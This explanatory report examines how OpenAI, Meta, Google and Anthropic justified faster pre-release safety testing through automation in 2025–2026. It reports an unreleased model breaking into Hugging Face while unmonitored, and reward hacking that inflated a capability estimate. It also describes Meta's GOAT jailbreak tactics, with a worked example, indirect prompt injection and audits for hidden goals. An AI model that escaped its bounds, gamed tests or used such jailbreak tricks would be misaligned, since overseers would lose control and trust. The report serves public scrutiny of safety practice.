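# Frontier developers' claims in 2025 that automated testing justifies shorter pre-release testing

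## How frontier models are tested before release, and what was reported in April 2025

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Before a developer releases one, its staff and outsiders test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network, and for bad behaviour, such as deceiving its users. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had cut the time for this testing from months to days (*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, 2025). OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had made the work quicker.

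The pre-release window runs from an evaluator's first access to a model until the model's public release. The evaluator may spend only some of those days testing. Whether automation can justify a shorter window depends largely on what testers do with their time.

### Who does the testing

The developer's own staff test a model first. In a February update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said that a preparedness team measured dangerous capabilities and separate teams worked on safety and alignment research. The company's leadership, rather than these teams, decides on release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rulebook for risks of severe harm, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, which leadership can accept or reject.

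Developers also hire individual experts. OpenAI brought in more than 50 to test GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, according to its *GPT-4 System Card* (a system card is a developer's published report on a model's testing and safety). Their fields included nuclear risk, chemistry, law and education. OpenAI acknowledged that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that its choice of experts had probably influenced what they looked for.

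External evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models. Three of them tested o3, the model at the centre of the Financial Times report, according to the system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). METR, a research nonprofit, measured how long a task the model could complete on its own. Apollo Research looked for deception, and Pattern Labs tested it on hacking challenges. External evaluators can test only what the developer gives them. OpenAI later described giving outside testers models with fewer safeguards, as well as early checkpoints, which are versions saved during training that may differ from the released model.

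Government institutes are the last group. The US AI Safety Institute tested early versions of o3 for cyber and biological capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute covered those areas plus chemistry and autonomy, and also tested an early version of the safeguards. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK institute wrote that it has been building its evaluation team since November 2023. It is not a regulator, and the trade association techUK (2024) stressed that the institute offers its results as early warnings and does not certify systems as safe.

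### Automated evaluation, expert red teaming and elicitation

In an automated evaluation, software gives a model a fixed set of tasks or prompts and scores the results, with little human work per run. Multiple choice is the simplest form. OpenAI gave o3 a set of 350 questions from the organisation SecureBio about what had gone wrong in virology experiments, and compared its score with a human average of 40%.

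One test of hacking ability is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model has to exploit a weakness in a program or server to recover a hidden piece of text. Software can check whether the text is correct. OpenAI collected more than 100 such challenges and gave o3 a Linux computer with standard hacking tools. It reported that o3 solved 59% of the professional-level challenges within 12 attempts.

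Developers often grade essay answers with an autograder, a model that scores another model's answers. OpenAI used an older model, o1-preview, as the autograder for its long-form questions on creating biological threats. The company compared o1-preview's grades with those of a biosecurity expert and adjusted the scoring guide in response.

In expert red teaming, skilled people try to make the model behave harmfully or reveal dangerous abilities, and they follow up whatever looks promising. OpenAI has organised campaigns of this kind since 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company first picks the experts and the areas to cover, then decides which version of the model they will test, builds an interface and writes instructions. Afterwards, staff sort through the findings, some of which fit no existing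 policy. For example, people testing the speech features of GPT-4o found that the model occasionally replied in an imitation of the user's own voice, and OpenAI then built a test for this behaviour.

Developers often turn human testers' findings into automated tests. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI took prompts that red teamers had written and had GPT-4 write many more like them. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the system refused or safely reworded each forbidden request. Staff can repeat such a test on later versions quickly and cheaply, whereas Ahmad and colleagues call the human campaigns "resource intensive" in both time and money. The two methods overlap somewhat, since developers also use AI models to write the attacks.

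Both methods depend on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. Evaluators vary the prompts, supply tools, or build a scaffold, which is software around the model that lets it act in several steps. They may also fine-tune the finished model by training it further on chosen data. Elicitation can change the results greatly. The launch versions of o3 and o4-mini refused every operational-planning step in OpenAI's long-form biology test. "Helpful-only" versions, which OpenAI had trained to comply even with unsafe requests, scored above 20% in every category. An evaluator with access to only the launch versions would have measured the refusals and learned little about what the models knew.

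The same holds for harmless skills. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* that scores on a well-known programming test were "highly dependent on the prompts and tools used". OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

### Machine time and human time

Designing a good test takes people a long time. The UK's AI Security Institute said its own test suites took thousands of hours of work. For one o3 test, on repairing faulty laboratory protocols, OpenAI had 19 scientists with PhDs answer the questions for comparison with the model. But tests can be reused, so much of this work can be finished before a new model exists.

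Running the test takes mostly machine time, so using more computers shortens it. Britain's AI Security Institute reports that it can now run several testing exercises at once. It has also released a tool that stops an automated run when the estimate is precise or stable enough, which avoids computing that would add little.

Tests can also malfunction. When OpenAI ran GPT-4.1 on the programming test mentioned above, 23 of the 500 problems would not run on its systems. OpenAI left them out and reported a score of 54.6%; counting them as failures would have given 52.1%. The difference is small, but a person had to notice the fault and decide how to treat it. Web access caused a subtler problem with o3. A model that can look up the answer to a hacking challenge may score well without being able to hack, so OpenAI plotted only the results without browsing.

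Transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, show behavior that a score leaves out. Pattern Labs noticed that the model it tested sometimes mistook a minor setback for a serious failure and changed its whole strategy. A 29% success rate on simulated network attacks would not have revealed that. In OpenAI's simulated break-ins, software could easily detect some intermediate steps, such as the model finding a particular password, but had trouble detecting others, such as the model getting its own code to run on the target machine. OpenAI omitted some of the hard-to-detect steps and called the resulting analysis a rough measure of progress.

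Finally, someone has to interpret the results. A score may be high because the questions have leaked onto the internet, or low because of poor elicitation, and a test that every new model passes no longer distinguishes safe models from dangerous ones. OpenAI describes its decision about whether a model has reached a dangerous level as a "holistic judgment". AI models can help with some of this interpretation, as autograders already do, but people still did much of it in 2025. Unlike test design, it cannot start until the model, or a closely related one, is available.

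### The Financial Times report

Cristina Criddle's article appeared on 11 April 2025, a few days before OpenAI released o3. The blogger Bernie Goldbach (2025), in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*, reproduced its text the next day. Criddle wrote that staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" to evaluate OpenAI's latest models, and that competitive pressure was the cause, according to people familiar with the matter. One person testing o3 called the haste "reckless". The main claims did not all come from the same people:

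| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests had become less thorough, with too little time and too few resources | Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, unnamed |
| Some testers of o3 had less than a week | "People familiar with the matter", unnamed, number not given |
| Testers of GPT-4 had six months | "People familiar with the matter", unnamed, number not given |
| Some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing | One person who had tested GPT-4, unnamed |
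| OpenAI had fine-tuned only an older, less capable model to check for misuse | Criddle, with comment from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher |
| OpenAI tested checkpoints and released later versions | Criddle, with criticism from an unnamed former member of OpenAI's technical staff |

Every testing time in the article therefore rests on anonymous sources. The two named critics, Adler and another former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, spoke about fine-tuning and the lack of regulation respectively, and neither confirmed the testing times. OpenAI acknowledged "a reduction in timeframes" but did not say how large it was. Some retellings were less careful than the original. For instance, The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reported that o3's testers in general had "just days", whereas Criddle had written that some of them had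 less than a week.

The six months for GPT-4 are plausible. According to OpenAI, the model finished training in August 2022, and the company began recruiting outside experts that month. It released the model in March 2023, about seven months later. But OpenAI spent those months changing the model as well as testing it, and the experts saw a series of versions with more and more safeguards. The company was also already using automated evaluations, which it had built to compare checkpoints faster, so the contrast with o3 is not between manual and automated testing.

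The two-month figure is harder to use as evidence because Criddle's source did not name the capabilities or explain the delay. Experts may have needed two months of probing to find them. Or nobody with the right skills may have looked before then, or an earlier version of the model may have lacked the capabilities. Only the first explanation would mean that the search itself has to be long.

There is little public information about how long testers had with o3. OpenAI's system card gives a duration of 15 days for METR's work but none for Apollo Research, Pattern Labs or the two government institutes. The 15-day figure is compatible with other testers having had less than a week.

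### The days around the report

OpenAI made three announcements in the week after the article:

- **11 April 2025:** The Financial Times published its report.
- **14 April:** OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, for software developers only, as Willison (2025), in *GPT-4.1*, noted that day. It did so without a system card, TechCrunch (2025) reported.
- **15 April:** OpenAI published the revised Preparedness Framework.
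- **16 April:** OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini with a joint system card, the first under the revised framework. The Safety Advisory Group had concluded that neither model reached the "High" level of dangerous capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing the framework, OpenAI wrote that it was improving models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed tests that could keep up. The framework requires every model it covers to go through what OpenAI calls scalable evaluations, which are automated tests that each measure a proxy for a dangerous capability. For each test, OpenAI sets an indicative threshold in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability.

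OpenAI calls its slower testing "deep dives". These can include expert red teaming, laboratory studies or assessments by external evaluators, and OpenAI says they are meant to check that the scalable evaluations measure the right things. The framework does not require a deep dive before each release. If a model stays below the indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action or ask for a deep dive to get more evidence.

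Within a week, OpenAI had confirmed that it was testing faster, credited automation with part of the change, and made automated evaluations the only kind of capability test required for every covered model. It had not said how much of the time saved came from running existing tests faster through automation, and how much came from people spending less time looking for dangers those tests didn't cover.

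## OpenAI's case that automated tests allow faster releases

In April 2025, OpenAI defended its shorter testing in a reply to the Financial Times, a spokesperson's remarks to a newsletter, and the revised Preparedness Framework. The reply and the remarks are only a few sentences long. The framework contains most of the reasoning, as well as the procedure a model must pass before release.

### What the company said

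The press mostly paraphrased OpenAI's reply. Windows Central reported that automating some tests had cut the time needed, and that OpenAI had tested its models for catastrophic risks and acted to reduce them. The only named person quoted directly was Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are" (TechBriefly, 2025).

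Heidecke did not mention automation in that sentence. The Decoder later wrote that automation had helped OpenAI strike the balance, which is a natural reading given the rest of the reply. But "balance" could also mean that OpenAI gave up some thoroughness for speed.

On 15 April the newsletter Obsolete reported that an OpenAI spokesperson, commenting on the article, had said "our safety practices continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that descriptions of reduced testing were not "very fair". The spokesperson also referred the newsletter to the new framework, which OpenAI had published around midday, shortly after the newsletter asked for comment. Obsolete quoted only two words of the complaint, so it is unclear what the spokesperson thought was unfair. Since OpenAI had already conceded that testing took less time, the spokesperson probably meant that the company had not reduced the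 substance of its testing.

OpenAI made or implied three claims in these statements, and each needs different evidence. One is that the tests themselves run faster. Timings of the same tests before and after automation would show whether this is true, but OpenAI gave none. The claim is still plausible because computers can run many tests in parallel.

OpenAI only implied that its testing still covers as much, with words such as "thorough" and "rigorous", and this claim is harder to establish. An outsider would need to know what testers looked for in 2023 and in 2025, including through open-ended probing that produces no score. Faster testing doesn't show that coverage stayed the same, since a company that automated half its tests and dropped the other half would also finish sooner.

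OpenAI's assurance about catastrophic risks covers only severe harm, which its framework defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI could test thoroughly for harm on that scale and still spend less time on other problems. For example, the April revision removed persuasion, the risk that models manipulate people, from the framework. OpenAI now handles that risk through rules for model behaviour, limits on political use and investigations of misuse.

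### Frequent releases and reusable tests

OpenAI wants faster tests because it now improves its models more often. It attributes this to advances in reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. A developer can make one by further training a model that has already learned from a huge body of text, with rewards for correct solutions. OpenAI wrote in the framework that such advances "can unlock new capabilities without as much training as the previous paradigm". It can therefore improve a model without repeating the long first stage of training.

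OpenAI's release record fits this account. When it announced the framework, OpenAI listed six systems for which it had published safety findings: GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. (Operator and deep research are agents that use the web on a user's behalf.) It launched the last four in January and February 2025. If OpenAI had tested each of them for six months, as it reportedly did with GPT-4, the four testing campaigns would have overlapped and drawn on the same small pool of virologists and security specialists.

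OpenAI only sketched the best argument for its position. Once experts have built a test and checked that its results reflect the danger, testers only need to run it on each new model and review the results. Suppose the expert work takes 60 working days and each run and review takes four. Testing five releases would then take 80 days, compared with 300 if experts repeated their work each time. Each release would also wait four days instead of 60. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also maintained that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models. If so, testers can start before training ends and shorten the wait further. Testing with a short pre-release window could then be nearly as thorough, because the experts would have done their work earlier.

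The argument works only if the tests catch dangerous models and stay valid as models change. The second condition is harder to meet if, as OpenAI says, a little extra training can unlock new capabilities. A model that is six weeks newer may then differ from its predecessor by more than the amount of added training suggests. OpenAI anticipated such jumps, and its framework covers incremental updates that bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". But someone has to notice the increase first, most likely through the automated tests.

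How accurate an automated test needs to be also depends on how close the model is to the danger threshold. A rough test is good enough for a model far below it, but as models get closer, the same error is more likely to put a model on the wrong side. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could.

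OpenAI's documents also use "scalable" in two senses. The framework links its case for scalable evaluations to a principle from OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, which favours safety methods that become more effective as models become more capable. A fixed set of questions instead becomes less informative as models approach a perfect score. An autograder might improve when OpenAI switches it to a stronger model. But the framework's evaluations are, for the most part, scalable only in the sense that staff can run them often.

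### From automated test to release decision

The first step is to decide whether the framework applies. It covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release publicly, and changes to existing models that could plausibly make them dangerous, such as letting customers fine-tune them. The Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases. The word "frontier" matters because OpenAI's stated reason for giving GPT-4.1 no system card was that it was "not a frontier model", as Obsolete recounted.

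OpenAI has to determine whether each covered model reaches either of two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three tracked areas. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches High in AI self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity is by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

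Quick tests cannot directly measure most of these effects. OpenAI cannot ask novices to build a weapon, and measuring how much faster its researchers worked would take months. Its automated tests therefore measure proxies, such as whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure.

Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds. They compare its scores on the scalable evaluations with the indicative thresholds. Because OpenAI sets the thresholds in advance, staff under pressure to launch cannot quietly raise them after seeing a high score, though they can still argue about what the score means.

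OpenAI wants its evaluations to have high precision and high recall. Precision is the share of flagged models that are actually dangerous, and recall is the share of dangerous models that the evaluations flag. When precision is low, staff waste time investigating harmless models. Low recall is the greater danger to the public because it means dangerous models pass. OpenAI gave no figures for either in the framework, though the safety of a fast release depends heavily on recall.

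Staff next compile the scores in a Capabilities Report, together with any observations that should affect how people interpret them. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and has three main options:

- It can decide that the model has crossed a capability threshold. It then recommends safeguards and an assessment of whether they work, unless OpenAI already has both in place.
- It can decide that the model has not crossed one. If the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, the group may recommend no further action.
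- It can order a deep dive if it needs more evidence.

OpenAI committed to working with external evaluators if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide on a release without their participation. The board can reverse a decision. In April 2025 the group's chair was Sandhini Agarwal, whom the spokesperson described to Obsolete as "functionally heading up all of the governance work". The framework sets no minimum number of days for any step.

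### A hypothetical model

Suppose OpenAI has trained one of its reasoning models for six more weeks and wants to release the new version. The tests below resemble real ones, but the numbers are made up.

| Scalable evaluation | Indicative threshold | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on failed virology experiments | 60% | 51% |
| Long-form questions on biological threats | 50% | 38% |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | 75% | 62% |
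| Research-engineering tasks | 40% | 23% |

All four scores are below their thresholds. Staff finish the runs in two days and spend two more reading some transcripts and writing the Capabilities Report. In the report, they mention that the model hit a length limit on several virology questions and left its answers incomplete. The Safety Advisory Group meets on the fifth day.

If the group considers the margins comfortable, it recommends no further action. Suppose leadership agrees and OpenAI releases the model within a week of the first run. OpenAI has then followed the procedure in full, even though no virologist or external evaluator has tried the model.

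A more cautious group might worry about the nine-point margin in virology, especially as the incomplete answers probably lowered the score. It could ask staff to repeat the test with a higher length limit, which would take a day. Or it could order a deep dive in which biologists try to get useful help from the model. That might take weeks, partly because the company would have to find and schedule the biologists. The framework allows either choice and sets no margin below which a deep dive is required.

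If the group asks for the repeat run and the virology score rises to 63%, the model is above one indicative threshold, but the group still has to use judgment. It can treat the model as High, in which case OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before release, or it can order a deep dive to find out whether the danger is lower than the score suggests.

A model with the original scores could also be unusually good at guiding a beginner through a failed experiment from photographs, a skill that none of the four tests measures. The Capabilities Report would be identical, and the group would have the same grounds for clearing the model. Biologists might discover the skill in an afternoon or miss it altogether, but they may never get the chance to look if the group orders no deep dive. The claim that coverage is no worse therefore depends on how well OpenAI chose its tests before this model existed.

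### How deep dives check the automated tests

OpenAI's answer to this problem is the deep dive. The framework's introduction describes deep dives as "periodic" exercises that validate the scalable evaluations, while section 3 describes them as extra evidence on whether a model has crossed a threshold. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* interprets this as cheap automated tests and, "less frequently", rigorous deep dives. OpenAI did not commit to running deep dives at any set interval. The Safety Advisory Group has discretion over when to request one, even when a model's scores suggest it may be near a Critical threshold.

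If the group mostly orders deep dives for models with high automated test scores, OpenAI will learn how often those scores are false alarms (precision) but very little about how often the tests miss dangerous capabilities (recall). To measure recall, it would also have to run deep dives on models that scored well below the thresholds. The periodic exercises could include such models, but the framework does not require it.

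In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, reports that the company then collected more evidence and ran additional evaluations before concluding that Astra had reached that level. This was one of several times in 2026 that safety concerns delayed OpenAI's work. It is good evidence that OpenAI will take more time over a model that looks dangerous, but it doesn't show how the company treats a model with low scores.

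Another incident that summer is more relevant to low scores. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. This was a lapse in monitoring, and no release test had failed. But OpenAI had judged that the model did not need closer attention, which is the same kind of judgment the Safety Advisory Group makes when it declines a deep dive.

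OpenAI has since lost confidence in parts of the framework. In May 2026 it still called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Constantin reported that by August the company was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building.

### OpenAI's later account of external testing

Seven months after the Financial Times article, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explained why the company uses outside testers and described three kinds of outside work.

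External organisations use their own methods in independent evaluations. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, they examined deception, hacking and the model's ability to work alone for long periods, among other things. OpenAI wrote that these evaluations "supplement" the ones it runs under the framework.

Methodology reviews require fewer resources from outside assessors. OpenAI used one for gpt-oss, two models that anyone can download and modify. Its staff had fine-tuned the models to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with them. Outside assessors then spent several weeks checking the methods and results rather than repeating the work, because few organisations had the equipment to repeat it. OpenAI changed its fine-tuning process in response to their comments.

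In the third kind, expert probing, OpenAI gave specialists in biology helpful-only versions of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent (a model that can carry out tasks on a computer). The specialists tested their own scenarios from beginning to end and scored how much the model would help both a novice and an expert like themselves. OpenAI said such experts supply judgment and context that "static evaluations alone may not capture".

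That admission qualifies any claim that automated tests cover as much as people do. OpenAI did not rely on automated tests alone for at least these two releases, even though the framework might have allowed it to. In the post, OpenAI neither repeated nor withdrew its statement that automation had shortened testing, and it gave no testing times for GPT-5 or ChatGPT Agent. The only duration it gave was for the "multi-week" review of gpt-oss.

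Contract excerpts in the same post may help explain why so few testing times are public. Outside testers need OpenAI's written approval before they publish research from their work, which OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and accuracy. The terms of their agreements are also confidential, so a tester whose contract fixed the length of access might need permission to reveal it.

*A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's advice to outside evaluators six months later, has more bearing on speed. It lists ways a score can mislead, several of which need a person to detect or correct. For example, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a human about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the test to get credit without doing the task. With those removed, the estimate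 fell to about six hours.

Underestimating a model's abilities before a release is more dangerous than overestimating them. In a UK AI Security Institute test that simulated a network attack, raising the amount of text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest setting. OpenAI calls an underestimate that evaluators could have avoided a "measurement failure". It recommends that evaluators review samples of a model's behaviour in every assessment.

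OpenAI addressed this advice to outsiders, but the same faults can affect its own automated tests. If people have to check for these faults at every release, testing takes longer than the automated run alone, and reusable tests save less time. The four days in the earlier example would be too few if reviewers found many suspicious transcripts. OpenAI also wants evaluators to report how long a test ran, but its list of details to publish omits how long evaluators had the model before release.

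In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot in which outside researchers work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the participants. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI looking for attempts by models to undermine human control during training, evaluation and internal use.

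Transluce's part is closest to the validation that OpenAI described in 2025. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. These tests measure alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, so the review will not show whether the automated tests for biological or hacking ability miss anything. The researchers may also see less than they had hoped. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

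## What Google, Meta and Anthropic said about automation and testing time

OpenAI said in April 2025 that automation had shortened its testing. Google, Meta and Anthropic also automated parts of their testing, and each said this found or fixed problems faster, or saved researchers' time. But none of the three seems to have said publicly in 2025 that automation justified a shorter pre-release window.

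The three companies also wrote mainly about automated red teaming, in which one model attacks another and adapts to its replies. OpenAI's scalable evaluations, by contrast, are largely fixed tests of what a model can do. Red teaming of this kind is closer to what a human red teamer does, so it could in principle replace some of the slower work. However, it mostly reveals how a model behaves, such as whether it refuses a dangerous request, and reveals less about how capable the model is.

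### Meta's automated attacker

Meta announced its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, six days before the Financial Times report. In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the company said that a tool called GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Testing) widened its test coverage and helped it "raise vulnerabilities faster". Meta wrote that automation now covered known risks, so its expert red teamers could focus on newer ones. It also continued to test by hand.

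Meta's claim is weaker than OpenAI's, because a company that finds flaws faster can either release sooner or spend the same time finding more flaws. Meta did not say which it did, and it gave no testing time for Llama 4.

GOAT, described in *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024), simulates a moderately skilled user who keeps trying to talk a model into breaking its rules. The attacker is a language model that Meta trained to comply with almost any request. Researchers give it a goal, such as obtaining a poem that glorifies the Nazi party, and descriptions of seven known tricks. Two of these are wrapping the request in a fictional scenario and forbidding the target's usual refusal phrases.

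Before each message, the attacker writes an observation about the last reply, a thought about its progress and a strategy for the next attempt. The target receives only the message. In the poem example, the target first produced verses with some moral doubts. The attacker then prompted it to imagine that the Nazis had won the war and to write as a victorious soldier, and the target complied. Each conversation lasts at most five rounds, and an autograder then checks whether any reply was unsafe.

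The researchers tried GOAT on 100 harmful requests, with ten conversations for each. It got a small version of Llama 3.1 to give at least one unsafe reply for 97% of the requests, and OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo for 88%. It did better than Crescendo, an earlier automated attack, on every model they tried.

GOAT is good at getting past a model's refusals, but the experiment compared it with Crescendo, not human red teamers, so it is hard to tell how much human testing it could replace. All seven tricks came from human testers or published research, which fits Meta's division of labour, in which people discover tricks and GOAT tries them far more often than people could. A high success rate also creates work, because someone has to decide which unsafe replies matter before the company retrains the model and runs the attack again.

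GOAT also does not measure what Llama 4 knows, which matters because anyone can download the model and train its refusals away.

### Meta's product reviews

The following month, Allyn and Bond (2025) used internal documents to report, in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. This sounded much closer to OpenAI's position, but the assessments were reviews of changes to Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook, such as new features and algorithm updates, not tests of Llama.

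Risk assessors previously had to approve a change before Meta could send it to billions of users. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms for itself that it has done so. It can ask for a human review but no longer gets one by default.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that human experts still handled novel and complex ones, and that it audited the automated decisions. Allyn and Bond reported that the documents showed Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, accepted some automation but warned that too much would lower the quality of reviews, and said that most product managers and engineers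 are not privacy experts. Katie Harbath, who had worked on public policy at Facebook, argued that a company that wants both speed and quality needs more AI because people "can only do so much in a period of time", but she also wanted people to check the systems.

The change shows that Meta was willing to automate safety reviews to launch products faster. It is weak evidence about Llama 4, since a questionnaire about a new Instagram feature has little in common with a test for hacking ability. The 90% figure is not the share of model testing that Meta automated.

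### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 as its most capable model, but without a model card (Google's name for a system card). The omission appeared to break promises Google made at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025).

On 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The tests included "assurance evaluations", which staff outside the development team run with prompts the developers have not seen. The spokesperson did not say whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

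Google's six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), published on 16 April, promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) quoted a Google spokesperson who called the charge of broken commitments "inaccurate". They also quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, who called the card "meager". He suspected that Google had not finished its safety testing, but also considered that it might have finished and was withholding the results until the model left preview.

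Google's account is closer to the second explanation, though outsiders could not check it in April. In its defence, Google said that it had done its tests and would publish the details later. It did not cite automation or make a claim about how long testing needs to take. The argument continued into August, when British lawmakers, in a letter published by the campaign group PauseAI, accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, as Fortune reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

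The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which followed in the summer, includes a different argument that could justify less testing before some releases. Google sets alert thresholds well below the capability levels it considers dangerous. If a model stays below an alert threshold, Google expects no model it develops before its next regular round of tests to reach the dangerous level, so one round can cover several releases. Google also tests outside the regular schedule when it sees or expects exceptional progress, and it ran its full set of tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro because the model was much better than its predecessor.

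This argument depends on capabilities growing fairly gradually, whether people or software do the testing. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed an alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, and Google responded by planning more frequent cyber tests.

### What Google claimed for automated red teaming

In Google's automated red teaming, some Gemini models act as attackers and others as autograders. The attackers try to get an unsafe or unhelpful reply from the target model, and they use the autograders' scores as a reward to improve their attacks. Google says this produces thousands of informative examples an hour and has "significantly accelerated the turnaround time from discovering to mitigating issues", partly because staff can quickly turn the discoveries into new tests and training data.

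Google was therefore claiming to save time between finding a problem and fixing it, but it didn't say how much. It reported that the rate of dangerous-content violations under the attacks was 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 24.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The drop suggests that the newer model was safer against these attacks, but the figures don't cover problems the attacks missed.

Google still relied on people for parts of its safety testing. It described automated red teaming as a complement to human red teaming. Staff read the replies that its automated safety tests flagged as violations and found that the apparent declines in safety were overwhelmingly false alarms or not serious. For biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Google used multiple-choice tests and had experts judge the model's answers to open-ended questions.

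*Gemini 2.5* reports that Google's existing set of hacking challenges gave little indication of progress since Gemini 2.0. Most of the challenges had become too easy or were still too difficult. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 74 of 76 easy ones and 11 of 13 medium ones, but only one of 13 hard ones. Google had also created a new set of 48 challenges, drawing on expert advice and records of real attacks. On that set the improvement was obvious, and the model solved half of the 12 hardest challenges. If Google had relied on the old tests to save time, it would probably have missed much of the improvement. Experts therefore have to keep updating automated tests, which reduces the time saved by reusing them.

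Google's most direct complaint about slow human testing concerned indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, to make it leak private information. In *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), Google DeepMind called the manual search for weaknesses to this attack "slow and inefficient, especially as models evolve rapidly".

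In the same post, Google DeepMind concluded that testing with static attacks alone gives false confidence, because some defences that worked well against a fixed set of attacks worked much less well once the attacks adapted to them. Even after Google had trained Gemini 2.5 Pro to resist these attacks, the most effective automated one succeeded in 63.8% of 500 test scenarios. Google's findings support automating the search for weaknesses, but they are evidence against using only the quickest kind of automated test.

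### Anthropic's auditing agents

Anthropic's reasoning came closest to OpenAI's argument for scalable evaluations. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic carried out an alignment audit, a search for tendencies such as deception or hidden goals. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published that July, it wrote that such audits take researchers a lot of time, and that without automation people might be unable to keep up as AI development accelerates. Anthropic proposed automating more of the audit but did not say that audits could therefore be shorter.

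It built three agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task on their own. To test them, researchers trained models to have particular flaws and checked whether the agents could find or measure those flaws.

| Agent | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Questions a model, searches its training data and examines its internal workings | Found a hidden goal in 13% of attempts, or 42% when Anthropic ran many copies and combined their findings |
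| Evaluation builder | Designs, programs, runs and analyses a test for a behaviour that a researcher specifies | Told models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs |
| Red-teaming agent | Holds hundreds of conversations in parallel to look for any worrying behaviour | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours |

These numbers are valuable because they approximate recall, for which OpenAI had given no figure. The investigator's improvement from 13% to 42% also shows that more computing can improve results without necessarily lengthening testing. But the combined agents still failed more than half the time.

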